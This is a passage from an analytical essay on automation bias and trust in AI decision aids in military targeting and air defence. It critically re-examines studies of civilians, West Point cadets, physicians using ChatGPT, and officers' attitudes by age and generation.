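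Suppose again that software proposes 100 strikes, 80 on genuine targets and 20 on mistaken ones. The table compares how many of each kind officers might approve under three displays.

| Display | Genuine targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62 |
| Explanation that makes the software more persuasive | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 |
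| Explanation that exposes some of its errors | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 |

If officers approve 72 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose, the persuasive explanation closes the approval gap between the two sources. But it raises approval of genuine and mistaken targets by the same ten percentage points, so officers approve more strikes without getting much better at telling the two apart. They approve eight more strikes on genuine targets and two more on mistaken ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each strike achieves and whom it harms. The third display is better than the second, although it closes less of the gap.

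Some evidence suggests that a more talkative machine can increase reliance without improving judgement. In the second American experiment, one version of the plain machine spoke to participants about their choices, while another showed its verdict in a text box. Participants changed their identification 68.9% of the time when the talking version disagreed, compared with 65.1% for the text box. The difference is small. Both versions' verdicts were guesses and the spoken remarks weren't proper explanations, so the result shows only that extra communication can be persuasive even when it contains no useful information.

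Proper explanations don't reliably help either. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback on their answers.

Seeing the source data can help when the operator has relevant information that the software lacks. For example, software might identify a man as a fighter because his phone contacted a known commander, visited a weapons store and later appeared near a launch site. An analyst who knows that the phone changed hands last week can see that the evidence may concern two different people. To an operator who doesn't know this, the three pieces of evidence seem to support each other, though they all depend on the assumption that the same man was carrying the phone. Showing the data may then just make a mistake look better supported.

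Another reader on Schneier's blog pointed out that someone who can see a system's inputs still can't tell whether the display shows all of them. If the software shows the three items that most favour a strike, an operator might never learn of a fourth that counts against it. The display would be more useful if it also showed the strongest evidence against the recommendation, the age of each item, and whether several items came from the same sensor.

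Jovchevski and colleagues propose designs that add friction, including "defeaters", a philosophical term for information that undermines a conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the advice, or providing it only on request. In an experiment they cite, such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice would also give researchers the record they need to measure reliance.

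These measures take time, so they are easier to use when reviewing a target list hours before a strike than when a missile may be twenty seconds away. An air defence crew would benefit more from a brief display of the one fact most likely to change its decision, such as a fault in the IFF equipment. Designers would need to test that display with both correct and incorrect recommendations, because a crew that gets better at sparing friendly jets might also let more missiles through.

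## How familiarity with AI changes reliance on it

People who know little about AI might follow its bad advice because they can't tell when to doubt it, or reject its good advice because they distrust all of it. The evidence that teaching soldiers about AI would prevent both mistakes is weaker than one might expect. In the largest study, people with some background in AI changed their answers after its advice more often than people with none. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, but their knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be the reason.

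### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or entirely hidden.

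After each answer, a "team member" usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, however well tested the adviser supposedly was.

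Participants then answered questions used to calculate an "AI background" index from 0 to 1. The index combines knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much a person has heard, read or studied about AI) and experience (programming, and use of applications such as translation software). Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the index because the quiz was so hard that just 25 people got both questions right.

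Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in AI increased. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to be too confident in it, and those who know a lot to recognise its limits.

### Where the curve peaks

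Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicted that people with no AI background would change their answer 20% of the time after AI advice. As AI background increased, the predicted rate rose to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the most background.

The model works with the logarithm of the odds that a person changes their answer. If x is the person's AI background, it adds this amount to the log odds:

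**1.289x − 1.547x²**

The expression peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Starting from 20% at x = 0, it gives 25% at the peak and 16% at x = 1, which matches the reported percentages.

But nobody in the survey scored 1, so the 16% is a projection beyond the observed scores. The highest score is 0.86 in the summary statistics and 0.90 in the paper's text, and the same calculation gives about 19% for either. The model predicts that the respondents with the most AI background would change their answers about as often as those with none.

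| AI background index | Position in the survey | Predicted share changing their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No measured background | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters of responses are below this | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest observed score | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

Most participants were on the rising side of the fitted curve, so the evidence for a fall comes from a minority of them, and the evidence about the far end comes from very few.

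The unadjusted averages peaked at an index of around 0.2, close to the average participant's, and fell beyond about 0.31, where the fitted curve is still climbing. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to the model's control variables, its adjustment for country and its clustered standard errors. The first two could move the peak, but clustering changes only the margins of error. Missing data may also have contributed. The model used 26,214 of the 39,903 answers that followed AI advice, probably because it dropped people who hadn't answered the questions about their politics or their views of AI. People who know little about AI seem especially likely to answer "don't know" when asked their views of it, so the low end of the curve may be unrepresentative.

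A squared term is also a poor test of whether a relationship turns downwards. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, explains that such a term can be statistically significant without a reversal, and the journal article *Two Lines* warns that in some scenarios the method gives the wrong answer every time. A relationship that climbs steeply and then flattens out can produce this false result. The proposed alternative is to fit one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, then check that one slopes up and the other down. Horowitz and Kahn relied on squared terms, though their unadjusted averages do show a fall. The finding that people with a little AI background changed their answers more often seems fairly safe, but how far the rate drops among experts is much less certain.

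These figures come from a June 2023 preprint. The published version, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) in *International Studies Quarterly*, makes the same general claim about a curve.

### Which kind of background matters

The three parts of the index produced different curves. As familiarity increased, the predicted rate of changing answers rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%, so people who had heard the most about AI changed their answers slightly more often than those who had heard the least. As knowledge increased, the rate rose from 22% to 25% and then fell to 16%. The 16% figure is also shaky because there were only 25 perfect quiz scores, so it is only weak evidence that education helps.

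Other research also suggests that using AI and understanding it have different effects. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study in which digital literacy increased trust in medical AI while AI literacy reduced it. According to the paper, novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, expected the most over-reliance at moderate levels of familiarity and the best calibration at the highest. The two accounts may be compatible, because a "moderate" user in one study might count as an expert in another, and heavy use isn't the same as knowledge, but an army couldn't use them to decide how much AI education is enough.

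The Dunning-Kruger explanation is also largely untested. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people knew about AI but didn't ask how well they thought they understood it, so they couldn't check whether people with a little background were overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Overestimating your own performance is different from overestimating a machine's, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that overconfidence fades as knowledge grows.

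Skill at the task mattered at least as much as AI background. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. That gap of at least seven percentage points is larger than the five-point rise in the fitted curve for AI background.

### When changing an answer is sensible

Horowitz and Kahn's main measure records whether people changed their answer, not whether the change was correct. A participant who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and then accepted the AI's correction counts the same as one who abandoned a correct answer. A rise in this measure from 20% to 25% could mean more automation bias, more good corrections, or both.

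The overall rate of 25% also includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, which would have been about half of them. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, participants changed their answers in about half of their disagreements with it. That is closer to the rate for the American civilians, who changed their identification 58% to 67% of the time when a robot disagreed.

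It is hard to say how much participants should have relied on the advice. It was no more accurate than a coin toss, so anyone with some skill at the task should have ignored it. But participants didn't know that, and their average practice score was only 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following advice that is also a guess.

An analysis in the preprint's appendix is better evidence than the curve that AI background helps people use advice well, because it takes accuracy into account. It covers changes of answer that corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among participants who had scored below 60% in practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the analysis leaves out people who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, so it can't show whether people with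 more background also rejected more good advice.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

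| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI background | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all those rounds | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

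The paper's two sets of error rates have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for some differences between the groups. These rates are about twice as high because about half the advice was wrong. The second pair better measures how often people followed bad advice, although the cadets' 8.3% is imprecise, with a 95% range of 4.4% to 12.1%.

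Even the second pair may include rounds in which the AI didn't mislead the participant. If a participant wrongly called a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI agreed, the AI hadn't changed the answer. The ideal denominator would be the rounds in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Cadets probably had proportionally more of these rounds, because their first answers were probably more accurate, so the published rates may understate their advantage.

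### An aversion rate that includes agreement

The counts don't support a literal reading of the aversion figures, in which both groups rejected correct AI advice in nearly half of all rounds. Nor do they support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect.

If half the advice was right, the cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds. The 229 reported cases of aversion are 89% of those. For the civilians, the 718 reported cases are 90% of about 796. But a person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. So the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of these rounds, when in practice they had been right 77% of the time.

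The count almost certainly includes people who gave the correct answer, heard the AI agree and kept it. The paper says its test used rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but 516 is close to the expected total for *all* the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, which makes about 524. The paper also defines following advice as switching to match it, so a person who already agreed with the AI couldn't count as following it. The appendix gives no coding rule that would exclude these people.

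With this coding, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly without needing advice would have an aversion rate of about 50%. The two groups' rates are nearly identical mostly because half the advice was right and people seldom changed their answers. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they could have rejected correct advice in only about 59 rounds, or 11% of the total. Time limits and hidden features may have made them less accurate, but their true aversion rate is probably still far below 44%.

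The cadets may simply have been more reluctant to change their minds. That would protect them from wrong advice but also make them reject more good advice. Whether they did reject more good advice can't be determined from the published figures.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI improved the cadets' judgement, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents the effect of training as established. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

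West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But cadets choose a military career and the academy selects them, and the study had no comparison group of cadets without AI training. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on technological knowledge. That is true of participants' first answers, but the study is about what people do when an AI disagrees with them, and three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could easily change that. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust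 for nationality. A survey of American students in 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

The difference in skill may be the strongest rival explanation. Cadets who could recognise the aircraft had good reason to keep their answers, whereas civilians who were right 52% of the time did barely better than chance. Some of the civilians may not have been trying. Someone who clicks at random will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, which looks like automation bias even if they never read the advice. Measuring how often people changed their answers after the AI *agreed* with them would help to check this. The American participants who worked with a robot almost never did so, but the West Point paper gives no such figure.

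The regression adjusts for practice accuracy and shows no significant effect, but this may not rule the explanation out, because accuracy could have two opposite effects. People who are better at the task give more correct first answers, so wrong advice has more chances to mislead them, but they are also less likely to follow it each time. If the regression includes rounds in which the first answer was already wrong, as its size suggests, these effects could cancel out.

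AI background also had no significant effect in the regression (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), while being at West Point cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 61% even after adjustment. This doesn't disprove Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because the regression modeled a straight-line effect and could have missed a rise followed by a fall. But it is hard to attribute the cadets' performance to AI education when people with more AI background did no better.

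Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets start further along the curve towards good calibration than the civilians. The unadjusted averages, which peak near 0.2, support this. But on the fitted curve, the cadets' average of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak, where people should change their answers most often. The researchers also rebuilt the index for this comparison, giving its three parts equal weight and adding technical degrees, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with those on the original curve. Neither the unadjusted averages nor the fitted curve gives a firm reason to expect cadets to do better.

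The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It was sensible, but the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right, so following them didn't help the cadets in this experiment. The cadets may also just have read the instructions more carefully.

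### Knowing about AI and knowing one system

The AI background index asked participants to pick out the main types of machine learning and to say whether they had used a chatbot or a self-driving car, among other questions. None of the questions concerned the aircraft adviser, so a person could get the top score and still not know which aircraft the adviser tended to misidentify. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 needed to know that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet, which a general course on AI wouldn't have taught them.

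Some evidence on general AI education comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

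The training clearly didn't stop bad advice from affecting the doctors. It may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. Some of the gap may also come from good advice raising the other group's scores, but the trial can't show how much because no group worked without advice.

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training used a newer version of ChatGPT, which again gave wrong recommendations in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with a rating and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. Three other AI models supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which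 one helped. The case-by-case ratings seem more useful, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt.

People don't learn a system's faults just by using it if they never find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start, and relied on it less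 only after seeing evidence of its mistakes.

This could help explain why familiarity and good calibration don't always go together. Someone who uses AI every day but rarely learns whether its answers were right may become comfortable with it without getting better at spotting its errors. The same could happen to air defence operators, who seldom get such feedback.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from general knowledge or from experience without feedback. They asked 418 British adults to rate their trust in an AI system that assesses skin lesions for cancer. Scores on a test of AI knowledge didn't predict trust, although the test had only five questions and wasn't very reliable. Familiarity with similar cancer-detection tools did predict how much people trusted individual results. Participants never learned which results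 were right, and their trust calibration didn't improve over 15 cases.

Learning beforehand that rotating or blurring an image could change the system's output affected some participants' trust in individual results, though not consistently. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The raw ratings of individual results support this less clearly, since the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions a further 5.4%. The gap was much larger for calibration, the distance between a person's trust and the system's accuracy. But accuracy differed between the sets of cases, so calibration would have varied even if everyone's trust had stayed the same. The study measured only trust, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the system's advice.

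People's general trust in AI may still affect whether they use information about a particular system. In the nine-country survey, participants with above-average trust in AI were considerably more likely to change their answers if they believed the algorithm had been extensively tested. This made less difference to participants with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a system's test record matters only to people who are willing to trust AI at all. An operator who distrusts all AI might therefore disregard good evidence about when a particular system works, and override the system when it is right.

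## Age, rank and generation in military attitudes to AI

In two surveys a month apart in 2023, American cadets reported more trust in AI than senior officers did. This fits what people often expect of "digital natives", that soldiers who grew up with the internet and smartphones will trust military AI more than their commanders do. If that is right, young crews might tend to follow a machine's mistakes while older officers reject its good advice. But the surveys can't show whether the difference comes from the cadets' generation, their age or their lack of military experience. They also asked only about imaginary systems, so they didn't measure how people use real ones.

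### The claim about digital natives

A 2023 student report from the US Army War College has a chapter titled "Gen Z is Likely to Build Trusting Relationships With AI". The Army's intelligence chief had asked the students how analysts aged 18 to 22 take in and share information. The Army's Mad Scientist blog then ran an extract, which Climateer Investing reposted in *The U.S. Army's Mad Scientist Lab Looks At The Issue Of Trust* (2023). In the extract, Colonel Derek Baird wrote that Generation Z was "likely (55-70%)" to trust AI more than past generations did. The percentages seem to express his confidence in the forecast, not the share of young people who trust AI. He reasoned that young people can look things up anywhere at any time and readily adopt new technology in their daily lives. The blog's editor worried that enemies could exploit this dependence, for example by corrupting the data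 an AI system learns from.

Other military writers make similar assumptions. The Modern War Institute's *The Changing Character of Followers* suggests that generations within a service may differ as deeply as the services themselves do. *Increasing Trust in Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Contexts* (Tudorache, 2025) draws partly on generational shifts in technology use to propose ways to build trust without encouraging overreliance.

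There is also evidence against the claim. Lushenko cites research that describes Generation Z as sceptical of AI. Axios' *Gen Z fears (and loves) AI* (2026) reports Gallup polling in which the share of Generation Z excited about AI fell by 14 points in a year, to 22%, while the share angry about it rose by nine points, to 31%. These were civilians, and excitement isn't the same as trust. Still, the generation's attitudes changed within a year, so something other than birth year must have affected them. A forecast based on how young people felt in early 2023 could be out of date before they finish their training.

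### Why one survey can't separate age from generation

Suppose a 2023 survey finds that 20-year-old cadets trust AI more than 45-year-old colonels. The cadets were born around 2003 and the colonels around 1978, so the groups differ in generation as well as age. A single survey can't separate the effects of the two, because its older respondents were all born earlier.

Let a be the change in trust for each year a person ages, and c the change for each year later that a person was born. Let p be the change for each calendar year that passes, as technology and the news affect everyone. Someone a year older than another respondent in the same survey was also born a year earlier, so the survey measures only:

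**a − c**

If trust is half a point lower for each extra year of age, people might be losing half a point a year as they get older (a = −0.5, c = 0), or trust might be half a point higher with each later year of birth (a = 0, c = 0.5). An army planning ahead needs to know which explanation is right. The cadets of 2023 will be about as sceptical as today's colonels by the time they replace them if age is the cause, but still more trusting than today's colonels if the cause is generation.

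Repeating the survey only partly helps. Following people born in the same year measures the age trend plus the period trend (a + p), and comparing 20-year-olds from different years measures the generation trend plus the period trend (c + p). Adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves these results the same. Even perfect data therefore can't separate the three straight-line trends without an assumption or outside information.

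Older members of the armed forces also tend to have higher rank, more responsibility and more combat experience. A colonel has usually served for two decades and may have answered for other people's mistakes, unlike a cadet. Colonels are also the people who chose to stay in the forces, which can make their attitudes differ from those of cadets. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 cadets trust AI and 40 don't. Twenty years later, 12 of those who trust it and 20 of those who don't are still serving. The share who trust AI has fallen from 60% to 38% without anyone changing their mind.

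### What senior officers trusted

Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them. He used a conjoint design, in which each officer rated several imaginary AI-enabled technologies whose features varied at random. In the scenario, the US Army adopts these technologies in a large war against a peer adversary. One might be an airborne system that carries out strikes without human control, is moderately precise, kills no more than two civilians and faces no regulation.

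Each officer rated nine profiles on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The profiles varied in nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and regulation. Because the features varied independently, the fully autonomous systems were otherwise similar, on average, to those under mixed human and machine control, so the difference between the two groups' average ratings shows the effect of autonomy. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

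| Feature of the imagined system | Mean trust (0 to 1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Mixed human and machine control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Officers trusted systems under mixed control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Their average trust in fully autonomous systems was still above neutral, but that average includes systems that gathered intelligence or relayed messages as well as strike systems. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12.

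Civilian deaths affected trust most. Going from at most two deaths to the highest number cut trust by 0.31, or about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, while going from mixed control to full autonomy cut it by 0.09. These results depend on the range a researcher chooses, so they don't mean that officers generally care three times as much about civilian deaths as about human control. One officer mentioned systems that killed 1,000 to 2,000 civilians, and a smaller range would probably have produced a smaller effect.

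That drop also may not measure trust. The officers rated their trust in each system after learning what it had done, including how many people it had killed. A low rating could mean that an officer expected the system to work badly, or that the officer thought it had worked as designed but killed too many people. One wrote of weighing the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved", which sounds more like a moral judgement than a prediction. Unlike these officers, an operator deciding whether to override a system doesn't yet know the outcome.

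Oversight raised trust as well. Systems under international regulation scored 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, a difference too small to be meaningful. Where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) and which other countries had adopted it made no clear difference.

The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses. It was also a convenience sample, made up of officers Lushenko could reach instead of officers drawn at random from the whole military. Each officer rated several systems, and the resulting 800-plus ratings made the comparisons between features more precise, but they still came from fewer than 100 people. The answers were fairly consistent, as officers' ratings of the same scenario before and after the main task agreed 87% of the time.

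Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to the officers' shared professional culture. But his sample was mostly experienced officers, so it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of rank. He didn't test for differences between generations, an open question on which he cites Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2025), among others. He also reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) found that senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College considered largely the same factors as the Americans. That makes it less likely that the American results are peculiar to the United States, but it can't show how junior officers differ.

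### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. In a January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, he reported that they trusted AI-enabled technologies more than their future commanders did. The cadets were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. He didn't think misplaced optimism explained the difference.

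This comparison is the most direct support for the generational claim. The surveys were only a month apart, so changes in technology or the news can't explain much of the gap. But the groups differed in age, birth year, rank and experience at once. Lushenko calls the cadets "so-called digital natives" and suggests that older officers may be inherently distrustful, but the same gap would appear if 20 years of service made people sceptical of new equipment.

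The cadets' tolerance for errors might not reflect greater trust, either. A cadet and a colonel could agree that a system misidentifies one target in ten but disagree about whether the mission justifies the mistakes, because they weigh the two kinds of error in the firing threshold differently. A cadet who has never had to answer for a mistaken strike may find the risk easier to accept, and learning how accurate the system is wouldn't change that.

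Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which addresses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. It may draw on the November 2023 survey, though Lushenko's article doesn't mention the paper.

Lushenko discussed the cadet research with Sparrow and Henschke in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. He said that cadets could be trained to trust and support "minotaur warfare", in which machines direct people in combat, about as much as they already trusted AI used for strategic decisions. He suggested that cadets could be digital natives but also "digital immigrants", people who have to learn a technology instead of growing up with it. That seems sensible, because growing up with a smartphone teaches someone little about how targeting software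 classifies a vehicle, so military training might matter more than birth year. But he gave no figures for the effect of training, and a survey at one point in time couldn't measure it.

Sparrow objected to treating digital natives as authorities on technology. People who grow up with something may understand it better than their elders, or may have stopped noticing its faults. He also warned senior commanders not to assume that younger people feel as they do. For example, a colonel who distrusts a system might not order crews to check its labels because checking seems obvious, even though the crews have never thought to doubt the system.

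### Differences within one generation

Young people in uniform can be quite wary of autonomous weapons. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019, nearly all of them (97.6%) between 18 and 24. They asked the trainees whether they would be willing to deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots, and described robots with four levels of independence.

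When a human controlled every function of the robot, 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 6% when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a defined area, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing, and the share who were uncertain more than doubled from 6.8%. Opposition was strongest when the robot was fully autonomous.

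Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority of trainees would not deploy with the fully autonomous robot, but their figures for each service don't quite support this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. More trainees were probably against deploying with the robot than for it, but many were undecided.

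The trainees differed despite being almost the same age. Among army trainees, 14% were firmly unwilling to serve alongside a robot that could make preprogrammed decisions to use force, compared with 7.8% of navy trainees. Service culture does not fully explain this difference, because most of their training so far had been shared across the services. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Galliott and Wyatt point out that some descriptions fit equipment already in use, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and doubt that the trainees would refuse to serve alongside it.

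The trainees agreed most about which benefits mattered. Between 83% and 89% said reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians was an important influence on their views, while fewer than 12% said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. The senior American officers also cared about protecting civilians and their own side, so the generations may have more in common than talk of digital natives implies. But the surveys used different questions in different countries, more than four years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

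Attitudes can also vary with a person's job. Macdonald and Schneider (2019), whose work Lushenko describes, surveyed people who coordinate air support and other fire for ground forces, such as joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft attacking targets near friendly troops. The respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. They may have wanted a pilot who could see the ground and shared some of the danger. According to the Modern War Institute article, drone operators in particular disputed the findings. The operators may have known more about what drones could do, or may have been defending their own work. A person flies such a drone from a distance, so the survey did not compare a human with an autonomous weapon.

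### Approving a system without trusting it

Officers' approval of a weapon can also differ from their trust in it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two war colleges in October 2023. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to read about AI that made either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the war, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it on a scale of one to five.

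Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight was also 18.3% lower. But support for tactical AI under machine oversight, the minotaur case, was about 6.5% higher than the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers feel obliged to endorse a kind of warfare they have doubts about. In the podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, he said senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders describe AI as decisive and necessary for staying ahead of an enemy. This is plausible, particularly in an organisation where careers depend on superiors' opinions, but the experiment didn't measure whether officers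 felt pressured.

Supporting something you don't trust can also be reasonable. An officer who expects an automated interceptor to miss three missiles in ten might not trust it to protect a barracks, but would still support using it if the alternative were to let all ten through. Support depends partly on what else is available and what the enemy is doing. A three on the trust scale also may not express the same strength of feeling as a three on the support scale.

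Officers tended to trust AI more if they thought that other countries' adoption of it forced the United States to adopt it too. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology had no clear effect on their trust. Perhaps officers who already like AI are more easily persuaded that the United States must keep up with other countries. Officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko takes this as a sign that knowledge raises doubts, but it is a correlation, and a higher degree needn't involve learning anything about AI.

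The gap between approval and trust matters in practice because approval helps determine which systems a unit receives, while trust can affect how people use them. An officer might approve targeting software for its speed, then insist that analysts check every target from scratch because nobody trusts the results. The unit would then not get the speed the officer wanted. If the software is unreliable, though, the checks may be worth more than the speed.

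### What people say and what they do

These military surveys measured attitudes. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but his respondents only gave ratings. Galliott and Wyatt asked trainees whether they would be willing to deploy with a robot, a choice soldiers don't usually get. When Ranes and colleagues observed military pilots in a simulator, the pilots' trust in the automation didn't predict how much they used it.

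The nine-country aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn is more useful here because it recorded whether people changed their answers after receiving advice. The participants were civilians aged 18 to 93, and age made almost no difference. In a linear model of the rounds with AI advice, the age coefficient is statistically significant but rounds to −0.000 per year, so its magnitude is less than 0.0005. Two people 30 years apart would therefore differ by less than 1.5 percentage points in how often they changed their answers.

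That model didn't adjust for people's background in AI, so if young people had relied on AI more because they were more familiar with it, the age coefficient should have reflected this. In the models that did adjust for AI background or one of its components, the age coefficients were also close to zero and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a large, steady difference in reliance between younger and older civilians, but it doesn't rule out every effect of generation. A straight line could miss a pattern in which the youngest and oldest participants behaved alike and the middle-aged differed. A near-zero result also shows only that a − c, the effect of ageing minus the effect of being born later, is near zero. The two effects could cancel out if people came to rely on AI more as they aged and later generations relied on it more to begin with.

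The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age, which is another reason to doubt that generation matters most. Whatever the cause, that gap was much larger than any steady difference by age among the civilians.

### What a repeated study would need

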